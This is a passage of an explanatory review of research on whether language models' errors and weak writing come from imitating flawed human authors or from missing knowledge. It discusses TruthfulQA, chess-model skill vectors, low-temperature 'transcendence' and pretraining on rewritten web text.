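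OpenAI researchers published an example of a human-like error that probably came from ignorance. nost reports that they asked models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Models with about 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" to both, as a child who had heard of only one president might. The larger models answered both correctly.

Even this ignorance was partial. nost gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates of office and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The small models' predictions were uncertain, but the right name was often among their ten most probable choices. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have partial knowledge, whether or not the answer looks human.

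The result of the test also depends on how much text the reader judges at once. A person could have written almost any single sentence in the Harry Potter sample, but the whole is unlike anything a person would write, because it joins three kinds of writing and brings a character back to life without explanation. A model could produce such a text by imitating a plausible writer for each sentence but failing to track which writer it was imitating. In that case, both accounts would be partly right.

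Readers are also not very reliable judges of what people write. The sample's change from plot summary to review to "Advertisements" looks absurd, but a careless web page might contain a summary copied from Wikipedia, a visitor's comment and an advertising label. If the program that extracts the text drops the layout, the training data will contain this sort of jumble. That could explain the change of genre, though not Dumbledore's recovery.

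### Scarecrow and TruthfulQA

Nobody tested the prompts in the GPT-3 dispute on people, so we don't know how many people would also have continued Marcus and Davis's story opening with a lawyer in a bathing suit. Two projects from 2021 went further. In one, readers marked faults in both human and machine text, and in the other, researchers wrote questions that people are known to get wrong.

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) introduced Scarecrow, a scheme for marking errors in paragraphs. By then, crowd workers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's text from human text when they judged it as a whole. Under Scarecrow, they mark each faulty stretch of text, choose an error type from a list in three groups, rate how serious the error is and explain the problem. The researchers collected about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, ten per paragraph. These marked about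 41,000 errors, or roughly three per annotation.

Marking individual faults is useful because overall judgements can hide rare but severe errors. As nost argued, if people can tell model text from human text only 52% of the time, that does not mean every sample is almost human. Most may look like ordinary news stories, while a few contain something like the Harry Potter summary.

Scarecrow can also supply the human error rates that were missing from the argument over samples. If people and a model make grammatical mistakes equally often but only the model contradicts itself, imitation is a poor explanation for the contradictions. But the scheme records the errors readers notice, not their causes. Readers would mark a false claim the same way whether the model copied it or guessed it out of ignorance, and readers who believed the claim wouldn't mark it at all.

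Lin, Hilton and Evans designed *TruthfulQA* to test for these shared misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and most are one sentence long. The researchers first wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely and discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

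TruthfulQA calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability in the training text. Larger models should repeat these falsehoods more often, because they predict their training text better. But they should make fewer errors that come from not having learned multiplication properly, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643).

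The results fitted this prediction. For example, when asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the smallest GPT-3 model gave the uninformative answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which another group trained on different data, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

The best combination of model and prompt gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access gave true answers to 94%. The scoring inflates the 58% because it counts "I have no comment" as true. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

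This scoring rule also makes the size trend harder to interpret, since a small model can score as truthful by saying nothing useful. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore ran a second version in which models chose between true and false answers provided to them. Larger models still did worse, and no model did significantly better than chance.

They made three further checks on whether the falsehoods were really imitative:

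- The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend as GPT-3, although the researchers had not used them to select the questions. Selection against GPT-3 therefore does not explain the whole result.
- Changing one to three words turned each question into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, so the form of the questions was not what defeated them.
- Rewording the questions made little difference to the scores.

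These checks make it unlikely that odd phrasing caused most of the errors, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out a weakness in the models' grasp of meaning. They also made the reasonable assumption that the false answers had high probability in the training text, without searching the training data to check.

*TruthfulQA* is stronger evidence for imitation than Marcus and Davis's six prompts are against it, because it tests a prediction about model size that does not follow from ignorance alone. But it does not show that the models could have done better, since they may never have learned the truth behind a popular falsehood. The paper reports that prompts changed how truthful the largest GPT-3 model was, but not the share of its answers that were both true and informative. This suggests that a cue for honesty mostly made the model more cautious.

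The scores are for models from 2021. An appendix covers four systems released soon afterwards, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could consult web pages. These scored higher, but still well below the person. Larger assistant models today do not necessarily follow the same downward trend, because their developers no longer train them only to imitate web text.

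### Writing quality when the content is supplied

By 2025, readers of assistant models' writing mostly complained about clichés, ornamental prose and unnecessary explanations, rather than plot errors such as dead characters reappearing alive. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested how much of this comes from a lack of content.

Each of the 50 writing tasks had a short and a long prompt. The short prompt gave about 30 words of content, such as a family Christmas with a father's new family and a daughter's excuse to stay behind. The long prompt gave 150 to 200 words, and was often half to three quarters as long as the paragraph the model had to write. Award-winning authors had written the original passages, and students on creative-writing degrees had written their own versions from the same detailed content.

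| Writer | Content supplied | Median score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Short | 4.8 to 6.6, depending on the model |
| GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detailed | About 7.0 |
| Creative-writing students | Detailed | 8.6 |
| Award-winning authors | Their own | 8.9 |

Detailed content helped the newest models, so a lack of content was part of their problem. But the students had the same content and scored 1.6 points higher. If the scores are right, that difference must come from how the models wrote.

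However, the scores came from a trained model, not people. Chakrabarty and colleagues first trained the model on 1,000 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. They then added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. The model may therefore have learned to reward signs of human authorship as well as good writing.

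Some of the 1.6 points may reflect how easy AI prose is to recognise. On their own benchmark, before the extra training, the scorer picked the better passage almost every time in the set that paired human text with AI text, but only 67% of the time in the set where both passages were human. A commercial detector of AI text got the first set entirely right and did no better than chance on the second.

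Comparing the same models on short and detailed prompts largely avoids this problem, but the improvement may be as small as 0.4 points for the best models. Individual professional writers agreed with the scorer's preference only 55% of the time when two drafts differed by half a point or less, compared with 80% when the difference was above three points.

The study also counts details of an imaginary Christmas as "content", but these are not knowledge of a subject. A model that writes them up badly has made a different kind of mistake from the one in the paragraph about wings. The result suggests that supplying content does not automatically produce good form. It does not show whether the models were imitating mediocre writers, had never learned to write better, or had picked up bad habits in assistant training.

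### Do a model's answers agree with each other?

nost saw GPT-3's output as the work of thousands of imitated people, with little connection between them. If that is right, a model's answers about the same case should disagree whenever a change of wording calls up a different person. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this kind of agreement.

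The study used 500 cases in each of three fields. Depending on the field, a model judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. It answered 16 separate prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

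Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

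Several prompts described the same decision in different terms. A model might have to act if the probability was above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at two to one. All three imply the same threshold. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, while the strongest model mostly did not.

The weaker models' inconsistency seems more likely to come from a limited ability to connect one judgement with another than from imitation. People are also sensitive to this kind of wording, which suggests imitation by the test of human likeness, but better imitators should then be more inconsistent, and the stronger models were less so. Assistant training may also have reduced the inconsistency by teaching the stronger models to follow instructions more exactly.

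These results make nost's picture a poor description of the best current models, at least for short decisions. They do not show that the models' beliefs were true, because the student who plays a consistent character would also give answers that agree with each other, even if those answers were wrong.

Longer text brings back some of the old difficulty. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and state a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore write an essay that is consistent throughout but argues for a view the model would have rejected on another attempt.

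### Where stock phrasing comes from

Many readers recognise the prose of assistant models by its short punchy sentences, denials followed by corrections, and paragraphs that end on a neat contrast. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the essayist Gwern blames assistant training, arguing that the underlying model can write much better but developers have made it bland by rewarding answers that suit a commercial product. Gwern points out that GPT-3 fiction samples from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 is far better at programming, and that ChatGPT long struggled to write unrhymed poems.

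Gwern gives no measurements, and chosen samples are weak evidence, as the GPT-3 dispute showed. These phrases also need a different test from factual errors. People write all of them, so the test must compare how often people and models use them, rather than check whether they appear. If human writers use a certain contrast in 2% of paragraphs and a model uses it in 30% of comparable ones, the model is not matching the frequencies in human text.

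A low sampling temperature could also cause such an excess, even without assistant training. Suppose a model has learned from web text to give a familiar phrase a probability of 40% and five fresher alternatives 12% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the familiar phrase would appear 69% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it would appear almost always.

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide indirect support for Gwern. They gave language models pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, and asked which was better. The human passage counted as the better one. GPT-4o chose it only 7.5% of the time, while OpenAI's later model o3 chose it 68% of the time. A developer who used a judge like GPT-4o to reward answers during assistant training would reward prose that already sounded like a language model.

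Ratings from the general public may have a similar effect. The scorer trained on professional writers' edits agreed with crowd preferences from a public comparison site only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Ordinary raters may like what professionals remove, or their choices may have been noisy or based on something other than the writing, such as which answer was more helpful.

Recent web pages also include text written with the help of language models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an estimate that language models helped to write 10% to 24% of the text in corporate communications, job postings and similar documents by late 2024. A model trained on recent web pages can pick up an assistant's habits by imitation, before its own assistant training begins. The first assistant models could not have learned their style this way.

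Assistant training is therefore a likely cause of the excess, but the claim that it is "not from the web" is too strong. A fair comparison would give a base model and its assistant version the same openings at the same temperature and count the stock phrases in both. The base model would have to be trained only on text that predates ChatGPT. Otherwise, a high count in both versions could mean that the base model had learned the phrases from earlier assistants' output.

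## Small models trained on writers of known skill

Nobody knows how skilled most web authors were, so when a model writes badly, it is hard to tell whether it is matching them or doing worse. Researchers therefore train small models on text from invented authors, or from real people whose skill is on record, so that they can compare the model with its authors directly.

### An encyclopedia with an incoherent type of author

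Andreas invented an encyclopedia written in equal parts by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, for example that cats are mammals, and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions that the author believes.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote each one. Of the new articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author. The other 36% were consistent only with an O-type author.

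These figures are close to the one-third share that each type had in the training text. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a network that had learned only how common each proposition is would take each proposition from the A set half the time, and only one article in 1,024 would contain nothing but A-type propositions. The trained network must therefore have kept to one type of author within each article.

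A simple classifier could also identify the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. That may be the highest accuracy possible. If each proposition is a single token, one in 16 O-type articles begins with five propositions from the same set. Even an ideal reader would misclassify those articles, and so would be right 97.9% of the time overall.

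Andreas then started the network from its average internal state on A-type articles. It now wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time and like an O-type author otherwise. The share of incoherent output fell from 36% to 11% without further training.

This network wrote incoherent articles because some authors in its training data did, even though it could write coherent ones. The experiment shows that imitation can make a trained network write badly. It doesn't show how often imitation explains bad writing by large models, which have far more to learn than two lists of propositions.

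### Does the model have the true answer when it gives a false one?

The imitation account implies that a model writing as an ignorant author could still produce the better answer. Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented arithmetic in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, "3 op 2" might truly be 5, by addition, and falsely be 1, by subtraction. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. The researchers trained a four-layer network from scratch on equations by both kinds of agent, each beginning with a marker for its agent.

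They then used *linear probes*, which make a prediction by multiplying each number in a model's internal activity at one point by a learned weight and adding up the results. Because a probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the model has already computed most of what the prediction requires.

The probes looked at the model's activity just before it wrote an answer:

| Agent whose equation the model was completing | Probe for the true answer | Probe for the false answer |
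|---|---|---|
| Most untruthful | 93% | 96% |
| Most truthful | 100% | 79% |
| Control: answer to an unrelated operation | 45% to 48% | 24% to 25% |

The model apparently computed both the true and the false answer, then output one depending on the agent. When it gave a false answer for an untruthful agent, the true one was usually present in its internal activity.

A marker identified the agent in this experiment, but a model trained on real text has to infer it. The two answers were also equally easy to compute, whereas a popular error about wings is much simpler than the correct aerodynamics. A model might learn the error well and the correct explanation hardly at all, so it would have no better answer to choose.

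The same network helps explain when a model can extend what it has learned about an author to a new subject. Joshi and colleagues left the fourth of four operators out of some agents' training equations, then tested the model on that operator for those agents. When the other agents formed a truthful group and an untruthful group, the model correctly predicted that an agent who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth. When each of the other agents was instead truthful about a different pair of operators, the model gave false answers for the most truthful of the tested agents, because that agent most resembled one that was wrong about the fourth operator.

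### Reading and changing a chess model's estimate of skill

The moves of a chess game can be written as text, and the players who chose them have measured skill. An Elo rating summarises a player's results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models of 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models were not given the rules. They received each game as a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and learned to predict the next character.

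The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games that Karvonen checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating memorised games.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe to predict from the larger model's activity whether White was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. For turns 25 to 35, it was right 90.5% of the time. The best probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, because even random weights preserve some information from the text. The gap of 21 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the model learned about skill than the 90.5%. The test also left out players rated between the two cutoffs, who are harder to tell apart. A probe trained to predict the exact rating was off by 150 rating points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

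A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the estimate of skill affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result is a *skill vector*, a list of 512 numbers. Adding it to the model's activity moves that activity toward its average in strong players' games, and subtracting it does the opposite.

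The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at level 0, which plays at a rating of roughly 1,300. In some games, both sides started from the normal position. In others, they started from a position reached by 20 random moves. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win:

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
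| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The fall in performance after subtraction is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a network could make it play worse, though Karvonen kept the changes small enough for the models to make legal moves more than 98% of the time. The improvement after random moves is stronger evidence. The vector is the same in every position, so it cannot specify which move to play, and the model must already have been able to play better.

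Author inference explains why the model did not use this ability. Twenty random moves look like those of very weak players, so a model that predicts how the game continues should predict more bad moves. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low skill.

### How much of the lost strength was imitation?

The random moves lowered the larger model's score by 52.9 percentage points (69.6 − 16.7), and the skill vector recovered 26.5 of them (43.2 − 16.7), or 50%. For the smaller model, the vector recovered 15.6 of 33.9 points, or 46%. Converting the larger model's scores into rating differences gives a similar recovery, about 55%.

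The vector is only a rough correction, so the experiment does not show that exactly half of the bad play was imitation and half was missing knowledge. The vector represents an average difference between two groups of ordinary games, and Karvonen added it at one fixed strength. If it only partly reversed the low estimate of skill, some of the remaining loss was also imitation. It could also overstate the share due to imitation by improving play in ways unrelated to the random opening. In games from the normal position, it added 2.7 points.

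People rarely reach random positions, so the model also had few similar examples to learn from. Unfamiliarity hurts Stockfish much less because it chooses moves by searching ahead. The part of the model's drop in performance that comes from unfamiliarity would be missing knowledge, which the vector could not restore. The skill probe may have responded to the strangeness of the positions, since Karvonen trained it only on ordinary games.

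The positions may also have been worse for the model's side, since a random sequence of moves can lose a queen before the model makes its first move. If such losses happened more often to the model's side, they would explain part of its 16.7% score, regardless of how well it played. If they affected both sides equally, they would pull the score toward 50%.

A cleaner experiment would train another model of the same size only on games by strong players, then have it play from the same random positions. It would have no weak players to imitate, so any loss of strength would have to come from the positions themselves or from their unfamiliarity.

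### A model that outplays everyone it learned from

Karvonen improved a model's play by changing its internal activity. Lowering the sampling temperature can also improve play, without changing the model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models with 50 million parameters, each only on Lichess games by players rated up to a certain limit. They then rated each model by its results in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

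At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The first model was several hundred points stronger than the best player in its training data. The paper calls this *transcendence*. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that limit.

A model cannot outplay the best player in its training data by imitating the players exactly. If the players contribute equally to the data, the mixture formula reduces to a plain average, so an exact predictor gives each move the average of the players' probabilities for it. At temperature 1, the average quality of the predictor's moves therefore equals the average across the players, which cannot be higher than the best player's average.

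A lower temperature favours the likelier moves. A move that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 becomes four times as likely at T = 0.5 and 16 times as likely at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, the program always plays the move with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the players.

Suppose that ten players each find the good move in a certain position 30% of the time and otherwise play a bad one. If each has a different favourite mistake, the predictor gives the good move 30% and each of the ten bad moves 7%. If all ten make the same mistake, it gives that mistake 70%. An intermediate case has five players who share one mistake, which gets 35%, and five who make separate ones. The predictor then plays the good move this often:

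| Players' mistakes | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 30% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| Five players share one | 30% | 38% | 35% | 0% |
| All ten share one | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

The good move wins the vote if it is more common than any single mistake, even without a majority. Low temperature therefore removes scattered errors, but it makes the predictor repeat an error that is more common than the good move.

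Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in 100 games by the model trained only on players rated 1,000. They used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimate from 37.8% to 39.95% on average. The gain was small for most moves but more than 5 points in some positions, as we would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The model still didn't play especially well. It chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

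Much of this model's weak play at temperature 1 was imitation rather than missing knowledge. It had learned the better moves and how often people miss them.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because stronger players' errors are less scattered. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who sometimes blunders at random, but the same is not true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. As evidence, they show that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits.

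Another possible explanation is that all three models ended up near 1,500 because a network of this size can't play any better after this amount of training. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters and learned from games with an average rating of 1,690, but its score against Stockfish corresponds to a rating of only about 1,450. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rating scales. If network size and training set the limit, the third model was held back by missing knowledge. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between these explanations.

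### Scattered and shared errors in written text

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues extended the voting argument from chess to simple English in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They took a large network of facts, replaced the real names with fictional ones, and created artificial experts. They gave each expert correct answers for a fixed share of the facts and false answers of the right kind, such as the wrong country, for the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs generated by the experts, made up of sentences in the form "The [relation] of [name] is [name]".

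With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. At temperature 0, the model gives the experts' most common answer, which is usually right because about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong ones.

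Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which a vote cannot correct. A model can still learn the truth if experts write mostly about what they know. In their experiments, a model trained on experts who each knew only 1% of the facts could be almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own fields. On the web, this would require aerodynamicists to write more about wings than everyone else does, which is doubtful.

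The vote also fails when a question requires combining facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, one-billion-parameter model on facts from many specialists, then asked it questions that joined two facts from different specialists. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. This failure fits the missing-knowledge explanation.

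*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares scattered and shared errors more directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

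A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would divide its probability equally between the correct solution and the possible errors. When the errors in the training data were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When they followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. Later runs with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same difference between random and consistent errors. At temperature 0, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

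The 59.0% goes slightly beyond the voting argument, because it is a preference for the truth at temperature 1. But it is modest, and the three smaller models trained on the same data did not show it. The preference would have looked much larger on the usual test, which compares the correct solution with only one of many possible errors. On that test, even a model that merely matches frequencies will seem to prefer the truth, because it divides the rest of its probability among the other errors. The model with the 59.0% result favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of these pairs.

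Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer correct solutions because they are easier to compress, but withdrew this claim after two confirmatory experiments turned out to measure something else. In one exception to the main result, a false rule of a different design, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, lost some probability to the correct answer.

Models also failed to correct consistent errors in real prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on, then trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text. The models showed no preference for the originals.

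### From chess to prose

Skill is probably easier to infer from a chess game than from an essay. Every move reveals something about the player, and one rating summarises how good the moves are. An essay's fluency, even if a model infers it correctly, is weak evidence that the author is right. Web pages also contain quotations, copied passages and comments by other people, which can make the author's own skill harder to infer.

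Small models have inferred some properties of authors from real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues in which a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether a reviewer was positive or negative and predicted film ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Skill may be harder to infer than attitude, because reviewers express their attitude deliberately and few authors intend to show incompetence.

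Research on students' computer programs is closer to the present question. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) trained models on students' code and found that the vector learned for each student could predict aspects of that student's behaviour. A model trained on students' successive attempts did better than one trained only on their final programs. However, because each student had a separate vector, the model did not have to work out from the code alone who was writing.

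The voting argument is harder to apply to prose. Zhang and colleagues report that lower temperatures also helped pretrained language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, but nobody knows the skill of the people those models learned from. Chess notation gives each move one standard form, so everyone who finds the best move votes for the same text, but a true statement can be worded in many ways. Suppose that 60% of writers explain something correctly in six equally common wordings, while the other 40% repeat a popular error in identical words. If all seven wordings start with different tokens, each correct version has a probability of 10%, and the error has 40%. At low temperature, the model will repeat the error, even though most writers were right.

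## Pretraining on the same content, written differently

Researchers can have a language model rewrite web pages and then train new models on the results. Suppose a rewrite keeps every fact on a page and changes only the prose. If a new model learns more facts from the rewrite than from the original, the original prose must have made those facts harder to learn. Poor writing would then be a cause of missing knowledge, as well as something for a model to imitate.

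A rewriting model rarely changes only the prose. It may also add knowledge of its own, correct errors, or turn the page into a format that resembles the tests. A higher score after rewriting therefore does not prove that bad style did the harm.

### Rewriting web pages in four styles

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, started from C4, a cleaned collection of about 170 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They had Mistral-7B, an assistant model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrase it in passages of up to 300 tokens, because longer passages often lost information. Their prompts asked for four styles:

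- **Easy:** a tiny vocabulary and very simple sentences, for a toddler.
- **Medium:** high-quality English like that of Wikipedia.
- **Hard:** terse and abstruse language, with rare words in place of common ones.
- **Question and answer:** the same material as a series of questions with answers.

They then trained new models from scratch on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. They kept the originals so that the new models would still learn to handle typos and untidy pages.

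One measure was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. On the Pile, a collection of text from about 20 kinds of source, the models trained with rewrites had lower perplexity than models trained on originals alone. The abstract gives the reduction as more than 10% and the results section gives it as 50%, so its size is unclear. A 10% reduction in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.11 per token, and a 50% reduction by 0.69.

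Gains on tests of knowledge were smaller and depended on the style. The following scores, in per cent, are for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. The first column shows the average over eight tests of general understanding, and the second shows the average over five tests of specialised knowledge. One of those five is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

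| Training text | General | Specialised | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion tokens of originals, repeated | 46.2 | 42.4 | 24.3 | 36.0 |
| 150 billion tokens of originals | 46.0 | 42.8 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| 35 billion tokens of originals, with Wikipedia-style rewrites | 46.7 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 36.5 |
| 35 billion tokens of originals, with question-and-answer rewrites | 48.4 | 45.0 | 26.1 | 41.4 |

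Nearly all of the apparent fall in specialised knowledge from the Wikipedia-style rewrites comes from one biomedical test, PubMedQA, where the score dropped from 55.0% to 46.2%. The average of the other four tests barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.4%. A model trained only on the Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 59.4% on PubMedQA, so that test is probably too noisy to support a conclusion. PubMedQA also accounts for about half of the gain from question-and-answer rewrites. All the MMLU scores are close to chance, so they are weak evidence about these models' knowledge.

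Better prose alone therefore did little for knowledge in this experiment, while a change of format did more. The question-and-answer text was easier to read than the originals, with a school grade of about 6 on a standard readability formula, compared with 7 to 8 for the originals and 10 for the Wikipedia style. But the tests also consist of questions, so a model that has read billions of tokens of questions with answers will be better prepared for them, regardless of what it knows. Maini and colleagues say this match in style is one reason for their gains. They also conclude that rewriting cannot supply new knowledge and only helps a model learn faster.

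### Corrections and additions by the rewriter

The largest gain was on *TruthfulQA*, the test of popular misconceptions. In longer runs with 85 billion tokens of originals, the score was 34.1% with originals alone, 44.0% with rewrites alone and 40.6% with a mix of the two. Maini and colleagues suggest that the assistant model may have corrected misconceptions while it paraphrased.

That would fit the imitation account. If 70% of the pages on a subject repeat a popular error and the rewriter corrects half of those, the error appears in 35% of the rewrites and 52.5% of an even mixture of originals and rewrites. A model that matches its training text would repeat the error less often. But the improvement would come from the corrected content, and the cleaner prose might have contributed nothing.

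To check whether the rewriter had added information, the researchers compared 1,000 rewrites with their originals. They used a program to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, then measured how similar each rewrite's list was to its original's. The similarity was high, so they concluded that the rewrites kept the meaning without adding to it.

This measure is too coarse to detect a few added facts, and the paper's samples contain some. One original is a recipe that breaks off as the cook adds spices to ground turkey. The Wikipedia-style version adds cooking times: five minutes on each side in the skillet, then two or three more under the broiler. Another original breaks off at a car that "is rated 8.4 by The", and the rewrite adds the name of a car review site.

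Some evidence also suggests that added knowledge was not the main cause of the lower perplexity. In a smaller experiment, pretraining on rewrites by Qwen (1.8 billion parameters) produced lower perplexity than pretraining on rewrites by Vicuna (13 billion). If added knowledge were the main cause, Vicuna's rewrites should have helped more, because the larger model presumably had more knowledge to add. However, the experiment did not include tests of knowledge, where any additions would matter most.

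Comparing the four styles with each other comes closer to isolating form, because one model wrote every version and could have added knowledge to any of them. For this comparison, Maini and colleagues trained only models with 128 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens. Average perplexity was similar for all four styles, and none was best for every kind of text. Each style helped most with text that resembled it, and choosing the best style for each kind of text would have lowered perplexity by 16%. On average, abstruse prose was about as useful as prose for toddlers, which counts against the idea that clear writing is generally easier to learn from, at least for very small models judged only by perplexity.

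### Rewriting that is meant to add content

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, gave the rewriter much more freedom. They wanted to recover pages that quality filters usually discard. Their method, ReWire, has an assistant model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, treat each page as a rough draft. They prompt it to identify the page's purpose, plan how an expert would achieve it, and write an improved version no shorter than the draft. A classifier then selects the best tenth of the rewrites, which the researchers mix with the best tenth of the originals.

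Their main score averages 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. They compared the mixture with the best originals alone, and with the best originals from a pool of pages twice as large:

| Model size and test | Best originals | Originals and rewrites | Originals from a doubled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 22 tests | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, 22 tests | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
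| 7 billion parameters, 22 tests | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU | 26.6 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| 3 billion parameters, MMLU | 25.1 | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU | 32.6 | 44.7 | 35.6 |

(At 3 billion parameters, the mixture contains 60% originals. An even split raised the 22-test average by only 0.2 points.)

The largest model's gain of 12 points on MMLU is the biggest in any of these comparisons, and much of it probably comes from the rewriter's own knowledge. One sample page is a string of random words and phrases such as "insert excel into onenote", apparently spam meant for search engines. ReWire turned it into a guide with numbered steps for three ways of putting a spreadsheet into a note-taking program. Almost nothing in the guide was on the page, so a model that learns the steps has learned them from the 70-billion-parameter rewriter.

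Such cases are probably extreme. Another page, on surgery without blood transfusions, had stray foreign search terms in its sentences. ReWire removed them and kept the page's main argument, but added a claim that avoiding transfusions lowers the risk of complications. ReWire's versions were less similar to their originals than Wikipedia-style paraphrases were, by the same kind of measure that Maini and colleagues used.

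Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on a public dataset in which another assistant model had written questions and answers about web pages. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on this dataset scored 38.0% on MMLU, compared with 25.1% for the baseline, but its average over the 22 tests was almost the same, at 36.3 compared with 36.2. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the question format helped because MMLU is itself made of questions. The dataset's pages also differed from the baseline's, so the format may not explain the whole gain.

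Models trained only on the best rewrites did worse than models trained only on the best original web pages, by 1.9 points at 1 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 3 billion. The two sets shared only about 18% of their pages, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap.

### Rewarding a rewriter for faithfulness

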